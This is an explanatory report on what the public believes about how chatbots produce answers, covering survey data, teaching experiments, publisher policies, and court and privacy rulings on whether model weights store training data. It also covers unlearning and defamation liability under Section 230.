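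Whether a proof's novelty or its correctness is harder to check depends on how famous the problem is. For an obscure Erdős problem, an expert may confirm a short proof in an afternoon and never learn that someone published it decades ago. For the Riemann hypothesis, correctness was harder to check. Novelty was hardly in doubt, because number theorists everywhere would have heard of an accepted proof. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in it, found with the help of AI models.

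## What the public believes and what follows from it

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what ChatGPT is doing when it answers a question, and offered them four descriptions. The pollsters weighted the sample to represent the adult population.

| Description | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
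| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person in the background writes | 6% |

Two thirds of respondents chose the database or the script, both of which are forms of literal lookup. The education researcher Mishra (2026) analysed Searchlight's full published dataset in *How do people think AI works?*. Among regular users of AI, 44 per cent chose the database and 27 per cent chose predicting the next words, practically the same as everyone else. The margin of error was 3.2 points for the whole sample and would be nearly six for those who used chatbots at least sometimes, who made up roughly a third or less of it. So the poll gives no sign that using a chatbot teaches people how it works. Block's argument suggests why, since a good answer looks the same from the outside whether a machine computed it or read it from a list.

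Eighty-six per cent of respondents correctly said that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Respondents were much less sure where the ability comes from. Asked how AI systems learn to write, 39 per cent said that they read huge amounts of text, 33 per cent that programmers wrote down rules, and 23 per cent that people typed in answers to millions of questions. The last answer resembles Block's machine, for which a team of people writes Aunt Bertha's replies. At least 11 per cent of respondents must have known that the system learns from text but not chosen the next-word answer. Some of them may have thought that it keeps the text and looks things up there.

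### The answer that counted as right

Mishra's conclusion that 72 per cent of respondents got the question wrong is a little harsh. The answer counted as right describes how a language model produces its output but leaves out almost everything the model does before each word. Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough total with an exact last digit, which "guessing" describes poorly. No option matched the view that the system works out its answer. Lin's list of six misconceptions begins with the idea that models are "just next-token predictors", so a respondent could pick the right answer and still hold a mistaken view.

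The database answer is also less wrong for chatbots that search the web or query other outside sources. Lin cites GeneGPT, which lets a language model query American genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of questions about genes, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. In a survey of six countries, Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 54 per cent of respondents had seen an AI-generated answer to one of their searches in the previous week. Only a third said they consistently clicked through to the sources.

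The four shares in the poll add up to 100 per cent, so the figures include no separate share for people who didn't know. Someone with no opinion would have had to guess, and random guessing would give each answer 25 per cent. The 28 per cent for the next-word answer is within the margin of error of that. But random guessing can't explain 45 per cent for the database or 6 per cent for the human writer, so respondents did prefer the database answer.

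No later poll seems to have repeated the question. The number of users has grown since, and Pew Research Center (2026) reports that about half of American adults now use chatbots, including roughly a quarter who do so daily. If regular use taught people little in 2025, this growth has probably not changed many minds by itself. In February 2026, Pew also asked which technology first came to mind when people thought of AI (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 per cent, and only 3 per cent named search engines. This is slightly at odds with Mishra's suggestion that people picture chatbots as something like search engines, though a first association is weak evidence of how someone thinks a machine works.

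### Trusting answers as retrieved facts

Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts will trust it more than they should, and suggests that this misconception may be at the root of many problems with AI misinformation. This is a reasonable inference, but the poll did not test it. It also assumes that people who believe in a database think its contents are accurate. The poll's wording was "exact answer", not "verified answer", and a person can believe that a chatbot looks up stored answers while thinking that many of them are wrong.

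The same poll asked what it means for an AI to hallucinate, and 51 per cent knew that the system makes things up. If the lookup belief makes people trust AI more, those who chose the database should have been less likely to know this. Mishra reports the two results separately and does not say how they overlap, so readers can't test this from the report. Users were slightly less likely than non-users to know what hallucination means, 49 per cent against 52, but the gap is too small to mean much.

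Other surveys suggest that the belief does not usually produce complete trust. Three months before the Searchlight poll, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11 per cent found its results very trustworthy. In the Searchlight poll, 45 per cent of adults believed that AI looks up answers in a database. Even if that group included everyone who found the results very trustworthy, about three quarters of the believers would not find them very trustworthy.

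This comparison is rough because the samples were different, and because Kelley and colleagues first showed their respondents a definition of AI as creating new content from learned patterns, which may have affected the answers. People can also rate a chatbot below "very trustworthy" and still trust it too much. But the numbers don't fit a strong version of the worry, in which people who think AI looks up answers in a database take whatever it tells them as fact.

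Learning that chatbots make mistakes doesn't necessarily correct the belief that they look up answers in a database, because someone who believes this can attribute a false answer to a bad entry or a failed search. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), researchers asked 63 students why AI hallucinates, and some of the answers assumed that a language model queries an internal database of knowledge.

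People may trust AI for reasons other than believing that it looks up stored answers. In a survey by Kelley and colleagues, people who thought AI very or extremely useful had about 21 times the odds of trusting its results compared with people who thought it useless. Being very familiar with AI multiplied the odds by only about 2.3. These are correlations, and familiarity is not the same as understanding, but finding AI useful seems to matter far more. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reviews experiments suggesting that fluent writing also increases trust. In one, several participants thought a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". Someone could trust a chatbot for these reasons without believing that it has a database of answers.

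*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 British adults. Depending on the topic, between 63 and 70 per cent trusted chatbots at least somewhat to be accurate on health, elections, climate change, legal matters and public services, compared with 38 per cent on personal relationships. On most topics, people trusted ordinary web search more than chatbots. The survey had no question about how people thought chatbots worked, so it cannot show whether trust is linked to the lookup belief. It probably also overstates trust, because the participants came from an online panel and 93 per cent of them had used a chatbot, compared with 58 per cent in a separate British survey in 2026.

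### Doubting that a system can do anything new

The belief could also lead people to underestimate AI systems. If every answer is already stored, it seems that the system can never discover anything nobody knew. This does not strictly follow, as endgame tablebases show, but it is a natural inference. A reader who generalized from Olson's column on the ten Erdős problems would have expected none of the proofs that followed a year later.

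No study seems to have measured this effect either. The closest evidence is about people who fail to use good advice from AI, for whatever reason. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with the usual resources, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with the usual resources. The doctors with access to it must have passed over much of what it got right, or never asked for it.

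The doctors' beliefs about the AI may have had little to do with their results in the earlier trial. In a follow-up trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI assessed the patient independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two views. The doctors' accuracy rose to 82 to 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent with conventional resources. The gain came from a change in procedure, without any attempt to change the doctors' idea of what GPT-4 was.

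### Explaining the machine to people

Changing a belief in some people and comparing them with others is a better way to find out what the belief does. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closest to this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, all under five minutes long, or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired.

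The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other groups. The machine video had no clear effect on these ratings and did not reduce trust in what the models write. People who saw the tool video trusted the output most, at 4.77 out of 7, and those who saw the companion video trusted it least, at 4.31.

In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. For each of eight factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach, participants read a response from an invented AI system called Theta and then chose between two answers. Half of Theta's responses were wrong and half contradicted themselves. On average, participants chose Theta's answer about 75 per cent of the time, and the video they had watched made no significant difference.

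The video did affect how people handled contradictions. Across all groups, agreement with Theta fell from 85 per cent when its response was consistent to 62 per cent when it was not. Among those who had seen the machine video, it fell from 87 to 57 per cent. A short explanation of the mechanism therefore seems to have made people slightly more alert to responses that contradict themselves. The experiment could not show whether the explanation also helped them notice false but consistent responses, because Chen and colleagues had chosen obscure questions, and people agreed with Theta at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

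These results bear on the lookup belief only indirectly, because nobody asked the participants whether they held it. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) did put it to people as an option, in *PatchLens*. PatchLens is a web page where people without technical training can experiment on a large language model. A learner enters two unfinished sentences, one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, each stopping just before the name of the city. A grid shows which words the model's internal state is closest to at each layer. The learner can then drag the state at one point in the first sentence onto the second, which changes the model's prediction from Rome to Paris. Anthropic's researchers ran the same kind of test when they swapped Texas for California.

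Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 61 non-experts to use either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an established teaching tool that shows the parts of a small model. Each person then took a 13-question multiple-choice quiz. Several of the wrong answers described literal lookup, such as the model returning the prewritten response that best matches the message, or finding the closest stored question and giving the answer saved with it.

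| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32 | 29 |
| Average score out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental effort reported, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |

The study was too small to tell whether the difference in scores was due to chance or the older tool being better. Nobody took the quiz before the session, so the results don't measure how much either group learned. The PatchLens group did better than guessing on all nine topics, but one of its three weakest was the difference between producing an answer and retrieving it. Most participants used AI several times a week, and they had just spent more than half an hour studying how it works.

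That topic rested on a single question, which may have misled some of the better-informed people. It was about a chatbot that cannot search the web and gives a correct answer. The researchers preferred the description that the model generated the answer from patterns and "nothing was looked up". They marked as wrong the description that the model had applied stored facts and rules from its training. Yet that fairly describes how Claude got from Dallas to Austin, using one stored fact to find another. The question does improve on Searchlight's in one respect, since it excludes web search.

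Teaching material can overcorrect in the same way. Padovani and Nissim's *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026) describes a jigsaw puzzle with explanatory cards, one of them headed "ChatGPT is not a database". The card rightly separates the model from any web search around it, but it also says the model has no way to "find back" any answer, which is hard to reconcile with a model that can write out nearly all of the first Harry Potter book. Padovani and Nissim have shown the puzzle to the public and are still measuring what people learn from it.

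Lincroft and colleagues point out that the evidence on whether such teaching improves judgment is mixed. Puppart and Aru found in 2025 that a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not stop students from adopting its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of the correct ones. This suggests that an explanation can lower trust without helping people tell good answers from bad. By contrast, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a two-hour workshop after which students reworded their questions better and judged the responses more accurately. Practice in checking answers may help more than correctly understanding how the machine works, but two studies with different lessons and tasks can't establish that.

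### The rules of scientific publishers

A mistaken picture of AI affects more people when an institution holds it, because the institution can write it into rules for thousands. Lin examined the AI policies of scientific publishers with this in mind. His taxonomy covers six misconceptions and explains what is true in each, what it confuses, what mistake follows and which question would expose that mistake. Besides the belief that models look up stored answers, the misconceptions concern whether models are mere autocomplete, whether they average the internet, what they remember about users, whether safety training is a removable filter, and whether they think as people do.

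The third picture is lookup, the belief that models just memorize their training data. It is partly true, since models do reproduce some passages. But people who hold it confuse what is in the weights with what is in the prompt or an outside store, and they come to treat all output as copied text. They then overlook whatever is new in the output and have no reason to look for the passages that really are copied. Lin recommends asking whether a given output matches the training data word for word, or nearly so. This is a good question, but outsiders can seldom answer it fully while companies keep their training data private.

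He then compared this scheme with policies in force on 1 April 2026 at the publisher SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association (APA).

| What the policy warns of | Whose policy | Lin's objection |
|---|---|---|
| A model may reproduce substantial text from other sources | SAGE, APS | It draws attention to copied wording and away from borrowed arguments and methods |
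| A model trained up to a certain date gives an incomplete picture | SAGE, APS | Many systems now search for newer material |
| The company running the AI will probably have access to what users enter | APA | Products differ in what they store and who can see it |
| AI cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking | SAGE, APS | It treats an ability as all or nothing, when reliability varies by task |

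His criticism about copied passages is only partly fair. According to both policies, a model "could" or "may" reproduce text, which is true, and an editor can give that warning without believing that models are lookup tables. Software can also detect copied wording, but spotting a borrowed argument takes a reader who knows the field. Publishers' general plagiarism rules usually cover ideas anyway.

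Lin's argument about emphasis is stronger. Barmina and colleagues found that models seldom copy long passages in response to ordinary sentences. A psychologist who asks a chatbot to draft a paragraph is more likely to get someone else's argument reworded without a citation. Lin says this uncredited borrowing is the more common failure but gives no figure, and it would be difficult to count.

Of the four statements, the one about creative and critical thinking has held up worst. It is a claim about what AI can do at all, and it comes closest to the idea that a machine drawing on stored text cannot produce anything new. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture counts against that idea. One can still deny that such a proof involves human thinking, but a journal's disclosure rule doesn't need to settle that question.

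The wording may matter less than it seems. Lin cites an analysis that found about 70 per cent of journals had adopted AI policies, most of which required authors to disclose AI use. Few authors disclosed it, AI-assisted writing kept increasing, and the rate was not detectably lower in journals with policies than in those without.

Public bodies' rules vary in how closely they fit the way AI systems work. After lawyers filed court papers citing cases that AI had invented, some American courts made rules about AI use in general, although the danger was the invented citations. Lin prefers the Generative AI Profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It distinguishes a model as first trained from one that a developer has adapted and from the finished product, and it asks developers to document any retrieval they add. That comes close to officially rejecting the lookup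 belief, since an agency that thought models were databases would have no reason to list retrieval separately.

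## Copyright and privacy law on whether a model stores its training data

Courts and privacy regulators often have to decide whether a model stores its training data, because copyright gives authors control over copies of their work, and European privacy law gives people rights over data about them. In November 2025, a German court and an English court reached opposite results a week apart.

### Nine songs in Munich

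GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) decided the case on 11 November.

According to LG München I's judgment *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers used simple questions to ask GPT-4 and GPT-4o for a song's lyrics by title, then for the chorus or a particular verse. The chatbot did not search the web, so the text had to come from the weights. Some of the lawyers' chatbots also had an instruction saying they were experts who knew all song lyrics and could give them correctly and in full. The answers contained changes, but the lyrics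 were clearly recognizable.

OpenAI argued that a user can provoke a model into writing almost anything. To show this, it gave the chatbot thirteen riddles and had it join the answers together. One riddle asked for six times six, and another for the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup (Neuer, also a German word for "new"). The answers spelled out two lines from each of two songs. The court thought this supported GEMA, because OpenAI had needed thirteen leading questions to get four lines, while GEMA had simply asked for the songs.

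The court tested for memorization by comparing the chatbot's output with the original lyrics. It reasoned that if a text was in the training data and a simple prompt produces a long enough match, chance is not a plausible explanation. It cited computer science research, including the 2020 study in which Carlini's group extracted passages from GPT-2. The court did not compare the results with songs the models had never seen, as Cooper's group did with new Wikipedia entries, but whole verses are too long to match by chance. It overstated its finding slightly when it wrote that the model had absorbed the lyrics completely, since the chatbot's versions differed from the originals. This hardly affected the result, because the court required only that the model could produce text in which the lyrics were recognizable.

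### Why the court called the weights a copy

German law treats any physical fixing of a work as a reproduction if people can perceive the work from it, directly or with a device. The underlying European directive covers reproduction "by any means and in any form". OpenAI said its models store no particular text and that their parameters reflect relationships between words learned from the whole training set. The court said it didn't matter whether this was called storing, copying or reflecting, because the model contained the lyrics in a form that let it reproduce them.

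It compared a model to an MP3 file, which discards much of a recording but is legally a copy of the song. It also compared a model to a type of JPEG that scatters the information about a picture through the file, arguing that a model can contain a song even if nobody can point to the part that holds it. Both comparisons are imperfect. A music player produces the same song from an MP3 every time, while a language model produces a text with some probability. All the data in a JPEG encodes one picture, but the weights that help a model write out "Männer" also help it write about tax law.

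In slides summarizing the German debate, the law professor Achim Förster (2026) reports that one scholar, Hofmann, finds the reasoning convincing at its core, while another, Peukert, objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work. The objection is fair for most of the training data but weaker for a song that the model will write out when given the title.

The court also held that a work can be fixed in a model even if it is hard to extract, for instance if extraction requires full access to the parameters. Read literally, that might cover the passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that Llama 3.1 70B has memorized too weakly for any user to extract. The court did not need so broad a rule, because GEMA had obtained its song lyrics with ordinary questions.

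OpenAI also relied on an exception that lets companies copy works for text and data mining, which means analysing text automatically to find patterns. The court accepted that the exception applies to AI training in principle, and that it covers the copies a company makes while collecting and preparing the data. But it found that the exception does not cover copies that remain in the finished model, because they do not help with analysis. OpenAI had described regurgitated text as an unintended "rare bug", which the court took as further evidence that these copies had no data-mining purpose. The court added that if developers cannot prevent memorization, the exception does not allow them to train on protected works at all.

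The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in the models and in the chatbot's answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI must also disclose its revenue from the infringements and pay damages. The court refused the company's request for six months to comply, partly because OpenAI had known of the complaint for a year and had said it could train a new model in six months.

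### Getty's photographs in London

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, alleging that it had taken millions of Getty's photographs from the web for training. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided the case on 4 November 2025, but by then Getty had dropped most of it. Getty had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty said produced infringing pictures.

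The remaining copyright claim depended on a rule about imports. British law forbids people to import or distribute an "infringing copy" of a work, which includes an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article, because Stability had copied photographs to make it, and people in Britain had downloaded it. The High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) states that Getty did not argue that the model contained the photographs.

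The technical evidence concerned size and training method. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, trained by adding random noise to a compressed version of each picture and having the network predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's prompt. A single photograph has a limited effect on the weights because each update also depends on the other pictures in the same batch.

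An expert witness, Professor Brox, compared an image generator's downloaded training set of about 220 terabytes with its weights file of 3.44 gigabytes. The pictures took up about 64,000 times as much space as the weights. For Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model, the training text took up about 430 times as much space as the weights. The image generator therefore had much less room to keep its training data, relative to the size of that data.

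Stable Diffusion has room to store some of its training data. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the experts on both sides agreed that the model can produce images nearly identical to ones it was trained on, and that the main cause is probably repetition in the training data. But the judge had no evidence that the model had memorized any photograph in which Getty held copyright.

Stable Diffusion had learned Getty's watermark, a grey banner with Getty's name that the company overlays on the pictures on its site. Some of the model's pictures included an imitation of the banner, and Getty won a limited trade mark claim on this basis. The watermark's appearance fits research findings on memorization, since the banner was on a great many training pictures, while each photograph beneath it may have appeared only once or twice.

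### Why the judge said it was not a copy

The judge agreed with Getty that an "article" can be intangible, such as a file in cloud storage. But she held that an infringing copy must be a copy, or have been one at some point.

Both sides relied on a 2004 case brought by Sony, in which the court found that a memory chip was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second it held illegally copied data. Getty argued from this that an article can be an infringing copy because of how it was made, even if it no longer contains a copy. Smith replied that the chip had contained a copy for a moment, whereas Stable Diffusion's weights never had. They were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". Stability had copied photographs to produce the weights, but that did not make the weights a copy.

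Getty warned that companies could now train models abroad without permission and bring them into Britain. The judge answered that Parliament cannot have meant the law to cover an article that is not a copy. This still leaves a gap that Parliament would have to close. Anyone who trains a model in a country with looser rules can distribute it in Britain, at least if nobody shows that it has memorized particular works.

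The same judge let Getty appeal in a short High Court ruling of 16 December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). No court had considered the point before, and she thought it was one on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". Her order also stated that Getty had abandoned its other copyright claims, so that nobody could later say the court had rejected them on their merits. Getty's appeal came before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' article *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

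### A second Munich ruling

On 31 July 2026 the Munich court ruled on a model more like Stable Diffusion. GEMA had sued Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. According to Tageblatt's newspaper report *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026), a central question in the case was whether the AI stores the songs.

Suno's system combines a transformer with a diffusion model. Suno trained it in the United States on millions of recordings, including the six songs in the case, which it had extracted from YouTube by bypassing a technical barrier. The judgment, LG München I (2026), states that the model does not contain the recordings as audio files. GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices" for "Forever Young", but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm.

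GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and between 4 and 14 times for each of the other songs. It said that it had picked the most striking output for each song and that the others infringed too. The number of attempts would matter a great deal for showing how often users get a copy. It matters less for whether the model has stored a song, because a system that had never processed "Big in Japan" would be very unlikely to produce its melody in 124 attempts. The lyrics do constrain the tune a little, since the notes have to fit the syllables.

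The Munich court ordered Suno not to store the songs in Germany "in the form of parameters or other data structures" in a model. It also barred Suno from copying them for training in the United States. Neither Munich ruling is final. The music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that OpenAI's appeal was still pending on the day of the Suno decision.

### Law, model or evidence

| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty v Stability AI | GEMA v Suno |
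|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Language model | Diffusion model for images | Transformer and diffusion model for music |
| Did the claimant say the model stored its works? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evidence from outputs | Recognizable lyrics after simple questions | No Getty photograph shown to be memorized | Songs generated from lyrics, title and style |
| Result for the weights | They reproduce the lyrics | They are not an infringing copy | Suno may not store the songs in them in Germany |

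The two rulings of November 2025 seem to differ mostly because the courts had different evidence. The Munich court had lyrics that the model had output. In the Getty case, the parties agreed that the model did not store the photographs, so Smith never had to decide what would follow if it did. If Getty had shown that Stable Diffusion could reproduce ten of its photographs almost exactly, her test might well have led her to call the weights an infringing copy.

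Differences in the law also help explain the different results, but less than those results suggest. British copyright law covers reproduction "in any material form", including electronic storage, which is nearly as broad as the European wording. The main legal difference is that Getty had to rely on the rule about imports, which requires the model to be a copy, because UK copyright did not cover training that took place abroad, whereas GEMA could directly challenge the copy it said was in the model. Another difference may emerge, since the Munich court treats a model's ability to produce a recognizable text as proof that the model contains it, and the English court has not said whether it would do the same.

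The type of model probably matters least in law. The experts in London agreed that diffusion models can memorize, and Suno's system is partly a diffusion model. But the type affects the evidence, because a model with less room for each training item will memorize fewer items, so a claimant will find fewer examples to show a judge.

Getty dropped its claim about outputs because Stability blocked certain prompts. Blocking prompts would not be enough for OpenAI to comply with the Munich order, which also covers the copy in the weights. OpenAI would have to remove the lyrics from the model, stop using it or buy a licence.

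The EU's Court of Justice may settle part of this question in case C-250/25, which a Hungarian court referred to it and which concerns news articles and Google's Gemini. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, expects the case to clarify the questions that the Munich court answered. An adviser to the Court of Justice has since suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini's infringing responses, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The judges don't have to follow that advice, and a ruling about responses could still leave the legal status of the model's weights undecided.

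### Collages and the US Copyright Office

In January 2023 three American artists, including the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt. Their complaint called Stable Diffusion a "collage tool", which implies that it assembles images from pieces of stored pictures. That is wrong as a general description, because Stable Diffusion starts from noise and its weights are too small to store clippings from billions of pictures. But the artists also alleged that the model held compressed copies of their work, which could be true of a picture that appears very often in the training data.

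Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the artists' complaint in October 2023, partly because he could not tell what they meant by compressed copies, but he let them revise it. In August 2024 he allowed the revised copyright claims to proceed. At that stage an American judge decides only whether a claim is plausible, so he did not rule on whether Stable Diffusion contains the artists' pictures. *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* (Tobitt, 2025) reported that Getty's US lawsuit against Stability was still going on after Getty's defeat in London.

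The US Copyright Office wrote in May 2025, in a pre-publication version of its report on AI training, that whether a model's weights count as a copy of a work depends on whether the model has retained or memorized a substantial amount of the work's protected expression. If it has, someone who copies the weights may also be copying the work. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first Harry Potter book but not of most of the other books that Cooper's group tested.

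The report does not bind American courts. A court that followed it would still have to consider fair use, which permits some copying without a licence, so whether a model stores its training data is less decisive in the United States than it was in Munich.

### Whether weights hold personal data

A similar question arises under EU privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person. It requires the information to be accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected and, in many cases, to have data deleted. These rights are easy to apply to a customer file, but how they apply to a language model depends on whether its weights contain personal data.

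The Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper of July 2024 that language models do not store personal data. A name may be split into several tokens, and the model learns mathematical relationships among them. In the authority's view, none of these tokens or relationships refers to a particular person. It concluded that merely storing a language model does not count as processing personal data, and that people cannot demand correction or deletion in the model itself. They can still make such demands about what users type into a chatbot and what it answers. Companies must also obey the GDPR when they train a model, but the authority said a breach in training would not make later use of the model unlawful.

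The argument that a model stores only fragments of names is weak on its own. Every computer file breaks names into numbers that mean nothing separately, yet a list of patients is still personal data. The important question is whether someone can put the information back together. This is possible for some people, since GPT-2 wrote out one person's name, address and telephone number. The Munich court rejected much the same argument when OpenAI made it about song lyrics. The Hamburg position is more convincing for the many people whose names occur once or twice in trillions of tokens, because a model is unlikely to have retained anything specific about them.

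In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gave a different answer in Opinion 28/2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators have to judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set and the chance of a user getting such data by asking questions, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. The assessment must take into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

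Like the Copyright Office's approach, this one depends on what a given model has memorized, but it demands more of developers. A songwriter has to show that a particular song is in the model, whereas a company that wants to treat its model as anonymous needs evidence that hardly anyone's data can be obtained from it. Studies of memorization suggest that this would be hard to show for a large model trained on the open web.

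In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case unrelated to AI, that data with names replaced by codes can be personal data for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder can work out the identities. The same model weights might therefore be personal data for a company that can extract the information but not for a customer who can't. The ruling gives some support to the Hamburg side of the argument, but it also makes a single answer for all language models less likely.

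### A false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill a third and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. In March 2025 the privacy organization noyb complained on his behalf to the Norwegian data protection authority. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the statement and adjust its model to stop it producing such errors, and to fine the company.

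By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web for information about people, and it no longer told the story. noyb objected that the false information might still be inside the model, which treats the story as something stored. The model more likely made it up when Holmen asked, as Claude made up a sport for Michael Batkin. Unlike a database, which returns a false statement only if somebody entered it, a language model can produce one that was in none of its training data, because it fills gaps with whatever is probable. A news story about a little-known person in a small town is fairly likely to be about a crime.

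So Holmen's case doesn't depend much on whether weights hold personal data. A chatbot's answer about a named person is personal data once it's written, and even the Hamburg authority accepts that people have rights over answers. Whichever view is right, he could demand that OpenAI stop ChatGPT from repeating the story. If the weights do hold personal data about him, he might also demand that OpenAI remove it, but that data would be the true details about his children and his home town, not the invented murders. A model that is readier to say it doesn't know who he is would probably help most.

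### Removing something from the weights

A program can delete a record from a database without changing the others, and anyone can then run a search to check that it is gone. A model has no separate entry for each passage it was trained on. The passages share its weights, so a developer can't remove one without affecting others.

The only certain way to remove data from a model is to train a new one without it. OpenAI said in the Munich case that this takes about six months, so a company can't do it for every person who asks. Retraining also wouldn't help someone in Holmen's position if the false story was never in the data.

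A method that takes less computation is to train the existing model a little more, so that it stops giving the unwanted answer. Researchers call this unlearning, though the model may still store the information and have learned only not to say it. Deeb and Roger tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They used several unlearning methods on a set of facts, then retrained the models on some of those facts and asked about the others. The retraining contained no information about the others, but it restored 88 per cent of the models' original accuracy, so most of the information had evidently remained in the weights.

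It is also hard to check whether removal has worked. A longer prompt may bring up a passage that a tester's earlier prompts did not, as happened with much of *Beloved*. A regulator who asked a few short questions after a deletion would learn very little about whether it had worked.

Companies therefore often use filters, which check the user's question or the model's answer and block certain names or claims. Filters work immediately and don't change the weights, but they are crude. In an earlier noyb complaint about a wrong date of birth for a public figure, OpenAI said it could block information about him but could not correct that one detail. Blocking a name also affects everyone else who has it. And if a developer publishes the weights, users can run the model without the filter.

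Filters may satisfy a person who only wants a chatbot to stop repeating a false statement, but they would not meet a demand to remove data from the weights, because they do not delete anything. Under Opinion 28/2024, regulators can order a company to delete an entire model that it trained unlawfully if lesser measures are not enough.

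## Who answers for a chatbot's false statements

Holmen could use data protection law to make OpenAI stop repeating a false story about him. To get compensation for a damaged reputation, people usually have to sue for defamation, roughly the publication of a false and damaging statement of fact. In the United States, a chatbot's maker may escape such a claim if the chatbot only passes on what other people wrote. The lookup belief therefore also matters in court, because the maker resembles a search engine if the chatbot retrieves its answers, but a speaker if it composes them.

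### Section 230

Under ordinary defamation law, a newspaper can be liable for printing somebody else's lie. In 1996 Congress exempted online services from this rule in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating them as "the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". The magazine Reason explains that if someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue that person but not Facebook's owner, Meta.

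The exemption doesn't cover content that the service makes itself. A content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of" the information, a definition that Eric Goldman's blog quotes in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), so two parties can both be responsible for the same statement. The housemate-matching site Roommates.com lost its protection because it made users disclose characteristics that discrimination law protects, choosing from a drop-down menu, before they could use the site. According to Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, a federal appeals court held that a site is no longer protected when it "materially contributes" to the content.

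### Is generated text somebody else's content?

In February 2023 the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, which was about whether Section 230 covers YouTube's recommendations of other people's videos. As a contrast, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI generates poetry and polemics, content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that this is not protected. The Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots aren't protected by Section 230, Gorsuch says* records that he then added "Let's assume that's right". His remark set up a question about YouTube and was not a ruling on chatbots. The Court later disposed of the case without interpreting Section 230.

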